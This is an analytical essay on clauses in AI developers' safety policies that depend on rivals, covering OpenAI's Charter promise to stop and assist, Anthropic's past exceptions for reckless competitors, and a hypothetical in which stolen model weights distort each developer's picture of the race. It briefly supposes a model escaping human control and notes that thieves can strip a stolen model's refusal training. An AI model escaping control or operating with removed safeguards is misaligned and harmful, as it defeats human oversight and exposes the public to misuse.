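# Clauses in AI Developer Policies That Depend on What Competitors Can Do

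## Competitor clauses and the test of a hidden theft

A competitor clause in an AI developer's policy makes the developer's duties depend on what another developer has, does or is about to do. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, promises in its Charter to stop competing with a safer project that comes close to artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, commits in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) to delay a very powerful model for safety reasons, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. Google DeepMind and Meta have similar but looser clauses.

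A developer can sensibly keep promises that depend on its rivals' capabilities only if it knows roughly what those capabilities are, and theft can suddenly make that knowledge outdated. A trained AI model is a very large file of numbers, so whoever copies the file has the model. If a rival steals a model and the victim never notices, or notices and keeps quiet, other developers won't know that the rival has the capability. They may keep a promise after its condition has lapsed, or fail to act on one whose condition has been met.

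### Safety policies and if-then commitments

Most competitor clauses appear in frontier safety policies, which cover the most advanced AI models of the day. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a Californian nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes these policies as protocols for keeping the risks of building and deploying such models at an acceptable level. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. Sixteen companies agreed to write one at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, and METR counted twelve published policies by December 2025. OpenAI's Charter, by contrast, is a short statement of principles with no capability tests.

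A safety policy works through if-then commitments. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, explained in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) that if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer delays deployment or development until they are. In his example, X is the ability to coach a malicious person through making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction, with a substantial chance of success. Y requires the developer to offer the model only where a determined user would reliably fail to get that advice out of it, and to store the model only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain a copy. A developer that can't do both should not deploy the model or even keep it.

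Nobody can run the decisive experiment for X, since it would mean asking volunteers to build the weapon. Developers instead use easier tests and can treat a worrying result as a sign that X is near, which leaves some margin. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) similarly ties safeguards to two levels of capability. A model with "High" capability needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development.

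The heaviest burden these policies place on a developer is having to wait. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve policies and conditions for halting development in eight. The promises also carry more legal weight than before. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework, and *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes a wider trend of new laws that use these documents to hold companies to account. Even so, some competitor clauses may not be legally binding. Anthropic calls its policy voluntary and handles legal requirements that differ from it in separate documents.

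### Why some duties depend on rivals

A plain if-then commitment applies no matter what other developers do. Anthropic's own policy worked roughly that way until February 2026, but the company now argues against this approach because the total risk from AI depends on many developers. If a careful developer stops to build safeguards while the others carry on without them, Anthropic argues, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace of development, the careful one loses its ability to do useful safety research, and the world may end up less safe than if it had kept going. This is a collective action problem, since all might be better off if all waited, but a developer that waits alone falls behind and gets little of the benefit. Anthropic has therefore separated what it expects to do regardless of other companies from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which it will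 not promise to follow alone. Its competitor clauses describe when it will hold itself to something like the stricter standard anyway.

The argument rests on the empirical premise that a careful developer does more good near the front with weaker safeguards than behind with stronger ones. Anthropic writes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen". The premise is also convenient for a company that sells models. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) note that no company's framework openly gives competitive disadvantage as a reason for considering rivals, though safeguards take money and time. They add that a reputation for safety can attract customers and staff, so adopting safeguards first may be less of a disadvantage than it looks.

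Conditional promises can also raise standards. If each developer will be careful as long as the others are, and each can check, then all of them can be careful without falling behind. Anthropic hopes for something like this and says it depends on developers giving "legible demonstrations" of their safety work. Other developers could hardly check the safety work on a secret copy of somebody's best model.

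OpenAI's framework relies more on marginal risk, the risk that one developer's model adds to the risk already there. If R(S) is the probability of some catastrophe when S is the set of models in the world, then the absolute risk after a new model m appears is R(S + m), and the marginal risk of m is R(S + m) − R(S). If S already includes a rival's model that will help anyone build a weapon, a second model with the same fault may add very little risk. Its developer may well see little reason to pay for safeguards that hardly change the total.

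Whether the difference is small depends on the harm. A terrorist may need only one helpful model, but a second still matters if he didn't know about the first, found it hard to use, or gains by combining the two. Williams and colleagues doubt that a developer can safely assume none of these applies. The accident risks from separate models come closer to adding together. Williams and colleagues give the example of a model with a 1% chance of escaping human control. If two such models fail independently, the chance that at least one escapes is 1 − 0.99², or 1.99%.

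A developer also has to choose which S to use. *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, describes two approaches. A developer can fix the baseline at a date such as 2023, which gives a clear standard but could handicap the developer if others proceed with weaker safeguards. Or it can let the baseline move with each new release, which could lead to what the Forum calls "risk creep". If, hypothetically, ten developers in turn each add half a percentage point of risk, and each considers that acceptable, the total rises by five points without anyone breaking a rule.

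Williams and colleagues also worry about a faster version, in which one reckless release prompts several companies to lower their safeguards at once. Other industries compare new risks with existing ones, but a common principle in European transport regulation is that a new system must be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. A clause tied to the least careful competitor reverses this principle by using the worst practice as the baseline. At least six of the thirteen organisations with a published framework in October 2025 referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models.

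### Yield, wait and relax

The clauses come in three kinds, which differ in what a competitor must be like to trigger them and what the developer may or must then do.

A yield clause applies when a rival is ahead and is also safe. The developer drops out of the race and helps. OpenAI's Charter contains the leading example, and the reason it gives is a fear that late work on AGI will turn into a race with no time for precautions. (OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.)

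A wait clause applies when the developer itself is ahead. With no rival close behind, a delay has fewer downsides and gives no advantage to a reckless competitor, so the developer promises to wait until it can make a strong case that its model is safe. The promise ends if the developer loses its lead. Anthropic's current policy has a clause of this kind.

A relax clause lets a developer lower its safeguards when a rival has a dangerous capability and lacks comparable safeguards. OpenAI added one in April 2025. To use it, OpenAI must first confirm the facts, announce the change, judge that overall risk won't meaningfully rise, and stay more protective than the rival. Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy also had a relax clause.

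Some provisions don't fit neatly into any of the three kinds. Anthropic also promises, in certain circumstances, to match competitors whose safeguards are better than its own. Google DeepMind says that some measures lose much of their social value unless the whole industry adopts them, but it doesn't name a definite trigger. The three kinds still cover the clauses with the most at stake, and a mistake about competitors has different effects depending on the kind of clause. A developer that wrongly thinks it is ahead delays for longer than it promised to, while one that wrongly thinks a rival is reckless weakens its safeguards for no good reason.

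### What a copy does to a lead

A developer's lead is the time its nearest rival would need to reach the same capability. Leads at the frontier are short. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in November 2026 that the American companies are usually a few months apart at most, and that their lead over Chinese models is rarely more than six to twelve months, according to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

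A rival normally closes such a gap by collecting data, improving its methods, buying computing power and training its own model. This work produces the model weights, the learned numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without training it. RAND, the American research organisation, counts them among a developer's "crown jewels" because they result from its spending on data, algorithms and computing power. According to *CloakLM* (2026), a technical paper on protecting weights, a competitor can serve a stolen model at negligible marginal cost, which eliminates the original developer's advantage.

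A developer that is six months ahead therefore loses its lead on a model once a rival has copied the weights and has the model running. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) puts the possible loss at years of technological advantage and warns that theft would make racing worse. Amodei's figures suggest the loss would be closer to months at the present frontier, but those months are all the time a wait clause can use.

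Two things limit how much a theft helps the thief. First, the thief saves the cost of training but still has to pay for the computing power to run the model. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that this could be most of the total cost for a model that needs a great deal of computation per answer and is used at the scale of today's leading models. A thief with few chips might run a handful of automated researchers while the victim runs thousands. Second, the thief falls behind again when the victim builds its next model, unless the thief steals that one too or uses the copy to speed up its own research.

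A theft can end a developer's lead and create a rival whose safeguards are likely to be worse. Karnofsky's primer for the Carnegie Endowment explains that someone who holds a model's weights can undo its training to refuse dangerous requests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that thieves also lack the reputational, legal and commercial reasons that legitimate developers have for deploying models safely.

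The same report identified no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. That is weak evidence about hidden thefts, which would not appear in any public count. Developers evidently take the possibility seriously. Anthropic is setting up new computing systems to better protect its weights, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

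### Alpha, Beta and Gamma

Three imaginary organisations illustrate the problem. Alpha trains a model that no one else can match. Beta, whose own models are months behind, secretly copies the weights and runs the model on its computers without Alpha's safeguards. It tells no one about the theft and doesn't sell access to the model. Gamma, a third developer that is also behind Alpha, has a competitor clause in its policy. Alpha may have one too.

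| Stage | What Beta has | What Alpha knows | What Gamma knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A working copy of Alpha's model | Nothing; it thinks it leads | Nothing; it thinks Alpha leads |
| 2 | The same | It suspects a theft but cannot confirm it | Nothing |
| 3 | The same | It has confirmed the theft and tells no one | Nothing |

Beta's capability and Gamma's ignorance stay the same throughout, while Alpha's knowledge changes. So if Alpha's clause leads to different conduct in stage 1 and stage 3, the difference must come from what Alpha believes.

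Whether a clause's trigger is true is a separate question from whether the developer believes it is true. Anthropic's duty to wait lasts until "we no longer believe we have a significant lead", which makes belief part of the condition, whereas OpenAI requires itself to confirm a rival's conduct before relaxing anything. In practice belief always matters, because a developer can act only on what it thinks is true.

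Suppose Alpha has promised to wait while it is ahead. In stage 1 it has lost its lead but has no reason to think so, and it goes on delaying in good faith while Beta runs the model that Alpha considers too dangerous to release. Suppose also that Gamma has reserved the right to relax its precautions if a rival is reckless. Beta is reckless, so the main condition is true, but Gamma doesn't know it. That may be fortunate, because Beta's copy is of no use to a terrorist who has never heard of it and cannot get access to it. If Gamma did lower its safeguards against misuse, the added risk could therefore be close to the full risk of an unguarded model.

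Stage 2 is harder to judge because suspicion comes in degrees. If Alpha thinks there is a 40% chance that someone has its weights, does it still believe it has a significant lead? Anthropic's policy gives no figure for how likely a theft must be. The company says that in many cases it won't have enough information to tell whether a scenario applies and will have to use its best judgment.

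## OpenAI's Charter: stop competing and assist

OpenAI first published its Charter in April 2018, according to the software developer Simon Willison (2026). To avoid a rushed race in the last stage of AGI development, the company promises in the Charter that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project comes close to building AGI before we do", OpenAI will "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It leaves the specifics to case-by-case agreements and suggests that a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

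OpenAI could make such a promise because of how it defined its mission, which is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. It intends to build AGI itself, but will also consider the mission fulfilled "if our work aids others to achieve this outcome", so it can succeed even if another developer builds AGI first. The Charter also gives OpenAI a reason to keep competing in the meantime, since OpenAI believes it must be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to deal effectively with AGI's impact on society. The two ideas are consistent if OpenAI stays near the front of the field and stops competing only with a developer it trusts that is closer to building AGI.

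### What the wording leaves open

OpenAI doesn't define "value-aligned" or "safety-conscious". The natural standard for value alignment is the Charter itself, in which OpenAI commits to using any influence over AGI for everyone's benefit and to avoiding uses that harm humanity or concentrate power too much. A rival might show that it is safety-conscious with a published safety policy or outside evaluations, but the Charter requires neither and names no outside judge, so OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival qualifies.

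OpenAI has a commercial reason to decide that no rival is value-aligned. OpenAI (2025), in a letter to California's Attorney General, described its competition as coming from "for-profit companies who are focused on private gain". If OpenAI meant this as a judgment of their values, no commercial rival could trigger the clause. But OpenAI also builds its models through a for-profit company, so a test that excluded every profit-seeking project would exclude OpenAI too. OpenAI's stated values have also changed. The mission statement in its tax filing for 2024 no longer contains the word "safely", according to The Conversation's *OpenAI has deleted the word ‘safely’ from its mission*. A rival could therefore be aligned with the 2018 Charter without sharing OpenAI's present views.

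The example trigger is only what a typical condition "might be", so OpenAI could insist on an 80% chance, or on one year, without breaking its word. To estimate a particular rival's chance of success, OpenAI would want to know about the rival's unreleased models, computing power and research plans, which companies guard closely. What counts as success is also unclear, because OpenAI defines AGI in terms of economically valuable work but gives no test for it. Two honest forecasters could disagree about whether a given model already meets the definition.

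"Before we do" could mean before OpenAI builds AGI or before OpenAI comes close to building it. Suppose OpenAI has a 70% chance of building AGI within two years and a trusted rival has a 60% chance. OpenAI must stop competing under the first reading, even though it is ahead, but has no obligation under the second. The first reading fits the stated purpose, because two developers who are nearly level are in the kind of race OpenAI feared. But if both developers had the same clause, this reading would absurdly require each to stop and help the other. The second reading is more natural for a promise to yield, and nothing in the Charter prevents OpenAI from choosing it.

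The case-by-case agreements would have to settle the largest practical questions. These include whether OpenAI would stop selling ChatGPT or only stop training more capable models, and whether it would lend researchers, give up its chips, or hand over its model weights. The Charter also has no condition under which OpenAI could start competing again, and the rival can refuse the help.

Competition law could also make this commitment hard to keep. Lawyers have warned that coordination among the large AI developers might count as restricting output and so break American antitrust rules, according to InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026). Amodei has suggested that the US government consider an exemption for cooperation on safety, while Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, thinks no exemption is necessary. They were discussing cooperation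 between companies that keep competing. A deal in which one leading developer stops competing and helps another would probably be harder to defend.

### The merger approach of November 2023

OpenAI's board fired Altman in November 2023 and then approached Amodei, the chief executive of its rival Anthropic, about replacing Altman and merging the two companies. Palazzolo's *OpenAI's Board Approached Anthropic About Merger* cites a person with direct knowledge who described the merger proposal as part of an effort to recruit Amodei as chief executive. Reuters' *OpenAI's board approached Anthropic CEO about top job and merger* (2023) cites two people briefed on the matter who gave a similar account and said that Amodei declined both offers.

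Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder and its former chief scientist, later confirmed the talks in a deposition. According to The Information, he told the attorneys that Anthropic at first expressed "excitement". He attributed the collapse of the talks to "practical obstacles", Marketing AI Institute reported. He also said that Helen Toner, then a fellow board member, had suggested the merger, which Toner publicly disputed.

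The approach to Anthropic did happen, though the people involved disagree about who proposed it. It is a poor precedent for the Charter clause because OpenAI's board was looking for a new chief executive during a crisis, and its reported motive was unrelated to any forecast that Anthropic would soon build AGI. The episode is more useful as a test of the clause's case-by-case agreements. Anthropic's chief executive declined within days, and despite some initial interest at Anthropic, the two companies couldn't resolve the practical problems. Altman soon returned as OpenAI's chief executive.

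### What the 2025 restructuring did to the clause

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and later ran its business through a for-profit subsidiary that the nonprofit controlled. In December 2024 it proposed turning the business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must consider the public interest as well as its shareholders. The nonprofit would have lost control of the business and done only charitable work, in fields such as health care and education. According to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), which a former OpenAI employee wrote with campaigners from two advocacy groups, the promise to stop and assist would have lapsed by default under that plan.

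The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise the nonprofit on the public's behalf, could have objected. They let a revised plan go ahead in October 2025 after OpenAI accepted a list of conditions, including a commitment to keep the Charter. A lawyer in the Delaware office called that commitment "one of the key concessions that we got".

How much the concession matters depends on its wording. The Delaware Department of Justice's announcement, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), describes a commitment that the new company will use the Charter's principles to carry out its mission. The memorandum OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025) is narrower, saying that the company will *publish* the Charter, "which describes the principles the PBC will use to execute the Mission" (the PBC is the public benefit corporation). Disputes go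 to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and the memorandum ends only if both sides agree in writing.

California could therefore sue if OpenAI took the page down, but it would have a much harder time suing because OpenAI had declined to help a rival. The Attorney General would need to persuade a judge that describing a principle amounts to a promise to follow it, and that OpenAI had wrongly applied conditions that the Charter leaves to OpenAI's own judgment. Not For Private Gain argues that the commitment would legally bind the new company only if it were part of the certificate of incorporation, the company's founding legal document, and it isn't. In a letter of May 2025, before the restructuring, the campaign had argued that the attorneys general could enforce OpenAI's adherence to the Charter as well as to its mission. If the campaign is right, the clause survived the restructuring but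 with less legal force.

OpenAI may also have some freedom to edit the Charter. The nonprofit must give California 21 days' notice before it consents to certain changes, including a new mission or a change of control, but amending the Charter isn't one of them. The memorandum refers to the Charter "as published at" OpenAI's web address, which could mean the text of October 2025 or whatever text OpenAI has put there since.

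Under the new structure, the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. On safety and security issues, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not the interests of shareholders. A decision under the clause could plausibly count as such an issue, since OpenAI justified the clause as a safety measure. The committee could then partly carry out the promise to "stop competing" by blocking releases, but neither state lists a power to make OpenAI assist anyone. If the assistance were a merger or a sale of major assets, the nonprofit would have to approve it in writing.

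Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to publish any information about how it would carry out the commitment. An August 2026 copy of the Charter page still has only the three sentences about it.

### The principles of April 2026

On 26 April 2026 Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, set out five principles for OpenAI: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. He doesn't mention the Charter or repeat the promise to stop and assist. The closest passage comes under resilience, where he expects periods in which OpenAI will need to collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further with our work". OpenAI would resume its own work after this collaboration, whereas under the Charter it would stop competing with another project and help that project instead.

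Index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version* called this a 180-degree shift and said it implied that OpenAI would put competing first if it had to. Altman's text doesn't quite support that reading. He notes how much OpenAI's influence has grown, but he also promises openness about "when, how, and why our operating principles change". heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) describes a broader shift in focus from the long-term risks of AGI to AI's current effects on work and education. AGI has also become less important in OpenAI's contracts. For years, a separate clause in its agreement with Microsoft, its largest early investor, would have ended Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI arrived. Willison noted that this clause appeared to end on 27 April, the day after Altman published his principles.

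The new principles also contain a serious objection to the old promise. Altman wants power over AI to be decentralized and warns against leaving it with a handful of companies. If one leading developer stops competing and puts its resources behind another, fewer companies hold that power. The 2018 Charter already committed OpenAI to avoiding undue concentration of power, so the tension isn't new, but OpenAI now gives it more weight. In *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026), OpenAI argues that developers must keep competing while they agree on common standards, and that no company should emerge as "the sole winner".

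The clause is formally still in force, since OpenAI has not announced in any of these documents that it has withdrawn the Charter. The Charter was still online in August 2026, described in the present tense as "the principles we use". But OpenAI (2026) wrote in its public policy agenda that June that five core principles guide its work, and these were Altman's five. OpenAI is obliged to California to publish the Charter, and Altman has promised to be open about changes of principle, so OpenAI should have to say so if it drops the clause. The newer documents are probably better evidence of what OpenAI would actually do, and a rival would be unwise to plan on receiving any help.

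### Whether a rival already qualifies

One argument that OpenAI should already be negotiating to assist Anthropic starts with Altman's forecasts. By April 2025 he had said that "AGI will probably get developed during this president's term", as quoted in Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*. "Probably" means better than even, and Donald Trump's term ends in January 2029, so by the end of 2026 the time left was only slightly longer than the two years in the Charter's example. Amodei says the leading American companies are usually a few months apart at most, so if OpenAI expects to have AGI by the end of Trump's term, it should expect its closest rivals to be nearly there too.

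OpenAI's recent conduct also makes it awkward to deny that Anthropic is safety-conscious. When Amodei called for slower AI development in September 2026, Altman publicly agreed and promised to copy one of his proposals, independent evaluators with employee-like access, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI collaborating with Google and Anthropic to address AI safety*. *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026) reported that the two companies were also negotiating a legally binding deal to test each other's commercial models for vulnerabilities. OpenAI's board had also once been ready to put Amodei in charge of the company.

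OpenAI has several possible replies, some better than others. One is that an old forecast can't simply be carried forward. Suppose "probably" meant 60%, and 20 percentage points of that fell before January 2027. If January 2027 arrives without AGI, the chance of getting it in the remaining two years is (60 − 20)/(100 − 20), or 50%, which is no longer better than even. This is correct, but it depends on numbers Altman never gave, and a somewhat more confident forecast would still leave the chance above 50%.

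OpenAI could also point out that Altman was talking about AGI from any developer, whereas the clause concerns one particular project. If success means being first, the competing developers' chances add up to 60%, and perhaps none of them has more than half. But the Charter refers only to a chance of success, not to being first. Several developers could each have a better-than-even chance of building AGI within two years, since one developer's success doesn't stop the others from succeeding later.

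The best reply to the argument that OpenAI should already stop competing with Anthropic and assist it relies on the Charter's words "before we do". On the natural reading, the clause doesn't apply if OpenAI is level with Anthropic or ahead of it. This reply defeats the argument for now, but it would fail once a trusted rival was clearly ahead.

OpenAI could point out that it never bound itself to the two-year figure. That would be enough to protect it from a charge of breaking its word, but it would also make the promise nearly useless to anyone else, because a rival can't relax about the race if OpenAI alone decides when the race is over.

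OpenAI would also find the clause difficult to apply even if it wanted to do so honestly. It writes in its November statement that it increasingly makes important safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards", and gives its September pause as an example. Without knowing what safety standards a rival follows, OpenAI can hardly be confident that the rival is safety-conscious. OpenAI has begun publishing its models' progress on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and hopes this will help to establish a shared yardstick. If other developers did the same, OpenAI could better judge who was close to AGI, but it would still learn little about their values or where their models came from.

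### A stolen model and the duty to assist

In this scenario, OpenAI is Gamma, the bystander with a competitor clause, and Alpha is a responsible developer close to AGI. Beta has stolen Alpha's weights and runs the model without safeguards. If OpenAI finds out, it has no duty to help Beta. The Charter has no rule about stolen models, but a project that steals one and removes its safeguards is neither value-aligned nor safety-conscious in any ordinary sense.

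OpenAI's duty to Alpha is unaffected, because the theft doesn't move Alpha any further from AGI. But the clause's purpose is harder to achieve, because if OpenAI stops, Alpha will still be racing a reckless competitor. OpenAI might conclude that Alpha now needs its help more, since extra chips and researchers could restore Alpha's lead over a competitor that has few of either. It might equally want to continue its own research as insurance. The clause has no exception for that, although OpenAI could ask for one in its agreement with Alpha.

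If the theft stays hidden, OpenAI may keep its promise in good faith and share its researchers, its training methods and perhaps its own weights with a company whose systems have already been breached. If Beta still has access to those systems, it may get whatever OpenAI shares. In the first stage of the scenario, Alpha doesn't know about the theft. In the third, Alpha has confirmed it and told no one, so it would be accepting OpenAI's help while concealing the fact OpenAI most needs to know. One could reasonably doubt that such a partner is safety-conscious. A well-drafted agreement would require the partner to disclose any breach before OpenAI handed over anything valuable, but the Charter doesn't require this.

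The merged project will also overestimate its lead by more than Alpha would have alone. Suppose Alpha is four months ahead of OpenAI and ten months ahead of Beta's own research. Before OpenAI yields, Alpha thinks it has four months for precautions. Once OpenAI joins, the nearest competitor Alpha knows of is Beta, so its apparent lead grows to ten months. But Beta is running the stolen copy, so Alpha's real lead on that model is about zero in both cases, and the error has grown from four months to ten because OpenAI kept its promise. The ten months would still be useful, since the precautions would make Alpha's own copy safer and the combined resources might produce the next model sooner. But the project would take its time because it believed nobody else had a comparable model, while Beta was using the same one.

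A more cunning Beta could benefit from the clause. It could present the stolen model as its own work, publish a sensible safety policy, add safeguards to the public version and welcome outside testers. OpenAI would see a respectable project that had suddenly come close to AGI. The clause's conditions would appear to hold, so OpenAI would stop competing and start assisting Beta. OpenAI could test the model through an ordinary customer connection, as it and Anthropic have discussed doing with each other's models. But such tests are for finding vulnerabilities and unexpected behaviour, and a stolen model with good safeguards might pass. OpenAI's best chance to ask for training records would be while negotiating an agreement, before it committed itself. If it discovered the theft afterwards, it could end the assistance but couldn't take back what Beta's staff had already learned.

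OpenAI itself could be the victim. The clause normally imposes no duties on a developer that is ahead. But if Beta stole OpenAI's best model, improved it and announced the result as a breakthrough, OpenAI might believe that a responsible rival had overtaken it. The clause would then commit OpenAI to helping a project built on its own stolen weights.

A strict reader could say that Beta isn't "building" AGI, because copying a file isn't building in the usual sense, and that only Alpha has come close to building anything. This reading is strongest if the stolen model is already AGI and Beta only runs it. If the model falls slightly short and Beta trains it further to reach AGI, Beta is doing some of the building. The example trigger also favours a broad reading, because it refers to a project's chance of success and not to how the project got that chance.

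The question makes no difference for a known thief, which fails the test of values anyway, but it could matter for a developer that holds stolen weights innocently. Beta's managers, for example, might have bought a smaller company without knowing that its best model was a copy of Alpha's. They may be sincere about safety, and with that model they may well have a better-than-even chance of reaching AGI within two years. OpenAI would then owe its help to Beta on the broad reading, but to Alpha, which trained the model, on the strict one.

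## Anthropic's exceptions for reckless rivals, 2023 to 2025

Anthropic's early policies allowed it to drop some of its own restrictions if another developer was careless enough, whereas the clause in OpenAI's Charter concerns a rival that OpenAI trusts. Version 1.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), from September 2023, made an exception for an extreme emergency. Versions 2.0 to 2.2, in force from October 2024, had a much broader exception in a footnote. Neither exception applies any more, because Anthropic replaced the whole policy in February 2026.

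### The emergency clause of version 1.0

Anthropic (2023) built version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy around AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the US standards for handling dangerous biological materials. It placed its models of the time at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if access to it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it showed early signs of being able to replicate itself without human help. Anthropic promised to strengthen its security before training an ASL-3 model, and its protections against misuse before deploying one. If it could build such a model but couldn't yet meet the standard, it would pause.

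The exception was in the policy's rules for amendments. Anthropic expected most amendments to be small, but it "could envisage a substantial loosening of these restrictions" in an extreme emergency. Its example was a "clearly bad actor (such as a rogue state)" scaling up AI so recklessly that an imminent global catastrophe was likely unless somebody stopped that actor. The example also required that AI be helpful in defending against the actor.

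The words "clearly" and "likely" imply strong evidence, but Anthropic gave no probabilities. It would act only in consultation with governments and would present the "compelling case" to the public as far as it could. Anthropic's board also had to approve any amendment, after consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that advises on policy changes. The change had to appear in the published policy before it took effect. But Anthropic set no limit on how far it could loosen the restrictions in such an emergency, and no date for restoring them.

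An ordinary competitor with poor safeguards would not have qualified. In a separate footnote, Anthropic said it judged how dangerous a model was by comparing it with existing sources of knowledge such as search engines, and that it excluded other companies' language models from the comparison to avoid a "race to the bottom". It thereby rejected marginal risk as a reason for weaker safeguards, so a rival's release of a model that could help someone build a weapon did not make it acceptable for Anthropic to release another.

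### The footnote in versions 2.0 to 2.2

In October 2024 Anthropic reorganised the policy around capability thresholds and required safeguards, which are the "if" and the "then" of an if-then commitment. One threshold is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

In a footnote to version 2.0, Anthropic wrote that it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer were to "pass, or be on track to imminently pass" a threshold without equivalent safeguards, and so pose a serious risk to the world. It reasoned that its own models would then add only a little to the total risk. If it lowered the safeguards, it would acknowledge the overall level of risk from AI systems, including its own, and "invest significantly" in persuading the US government to reduce that risk through regulation.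 Anthropic kept this wording in versions 2.1 and 2.2.

This exception was much easier to trigger than the emergency clause. The rival didn't have to be malicious and no catastrophe had to be imminent, so a well-meaning company with weak safeguards could qualify. Anthropic set no standard of evidence for deciding that a rival had passed a threshold, and it didn't have to name the rival or publish its evidence. It no longer had to consult a government first, and it could lower its safeguards before doing the lobbying it promised. But the exception was in a footnote to a sentence about changing the policy, so Anthropic would presumably have had to get its board's approval and publish the lower safeguards before using them.

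Anthropic still ignored rivals when judging how dangerous its own models were. For the weapons threshold, it compared its models with what people could find online in 2023. A rival's recklessness therefore had no effect on how dangerous Anthropic's model was judged to be, but it could make weaker protection for that model acceptable. That is hard to reconcile with the position Anthropic had taken a year earlier.

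The new exception was easy to miss. The changelog in version 2.1 of Anthropic's policy lists the most notable changes made in version 2.0 but omits it. The changelog describes the 2024 update as "maintaining our commitment not to train or deploy models" without adequate safeguards.

### Whether the pause commitment was unconditional

Many people understood the RSP as a promise that Anthropic would stop if it couldn't proceed safely, whatever its competitors did, and Anthropic gave them good reasons to think so. In version 1.0, it promised to manage its plans and finances so that it could afford to pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, described the RSP as something the company was "unilaterally adopting" and the pause commitment as "perhaps the most notable aspect". Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher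 who had helped to draft the policy, titled an October 2023 essay *RSPs are pauses done right*. Critics also say that Anthropic employees told them in private that the policy was binding, although outsiders can't check those conversations.

Anthropic's promises in the second generation of the policy were just as concrete. Under version 2.1, Anthropic would pause training a new model if the model was as capable as one that needed ASL-3 security and that security wasn't ready. If it could not adequately protect an existing model even with temporary measures, it would withdraw the model from use or delete its weights.

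Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work mainly on the RSP, disputes the unconditional reading. He says a substantial voluntary pause was never a core goal of such policies, which were meant to test practices that regulators could later require, build agreement about the risks, and push companies to work harder on safeguards. But he wishes the original RSP had given less of an impression of a unilateral commitment.

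The people who developed responsible scaling policies expected exceptions. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) advised developers to leave some flexibility in their policies in case others rushed ahead. A developer that used this flexibility should tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its scaling was no longer safe. Karnofsky's primer for the Carnegie Endowment offered a sample clause that let a developer abandon its commitments if someone who wasn't following them was close to building more capable models.

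This shows what the designers had in mind, but it is weaker evidence of what Anthropic's readers should have understood. METR published its advice a week after version 1.0, and the Carnegie primer appeared a year later. Anthropic's emergency clause was also far narrower than Karnofsky's sample, so a reader who compared the two could reasonably have concluded that Anthropic had chosen stricter limits than it needed to.

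Calling Anthropic's promise to pause "unconditional" was too strong, since both generations of the policy contained published exceptions. But it was fair to read version 1.0 as a promise to pause even if ordinary competitors didn't. Reading version 2.0 that way was a mistake, though Anthropic did little to correct it.

The exceptions mattered less than they appear to, because Anthropic could also amend the policy. Critics argue that a company hasn't committed itself to anything if it can rewrite the commitment when it becomes inconvenient. Karnofsky replies that rewriting was far from easy, since he began pushing for the new version in February 2025 and it took a year. Such a delay would constrain a company in a sudden crisis, but much less if the company could see the difficulty coming. Anthropic eventually rewrote the policy without using the footnote.

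The early commitment was also incomplete. In *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?*, a dialogue about the new policies, one participant called Anthropic's version an "IOU on the most important questions". Anthropic had only promised to define ASL-4 before training an ASL-3 model. It had not yet defined that level or the safeguards it would require, so nobody could yet say what would have made Anthropic pause for the most dangerous models.

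### A stolen model under version 1.0

Suppose a state laboratory steals one of Anthropic's ASL-3 models. This could happen even if Anthropic followed its policy perfectly, because the security it promised for such models was meant to make theft unlikely for criminals but only expensive for states. Anthropic was therefore prepared to build models that a determined state could steal, and to risk strengthening the kind of actor its emergency clause was written for.

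Even so, the theft might not have triggered the clause. A state that steals a dangerous model and strips out its safeguards is plausibly a "clearly bad actor", but it may not be scaling, which Anthropic defined as increasing the capabilities of AI systems through more computing power in training or better algorithms. Copying a model would not meet that definition unless Beta then trained the copy further or used it to improve its own models.

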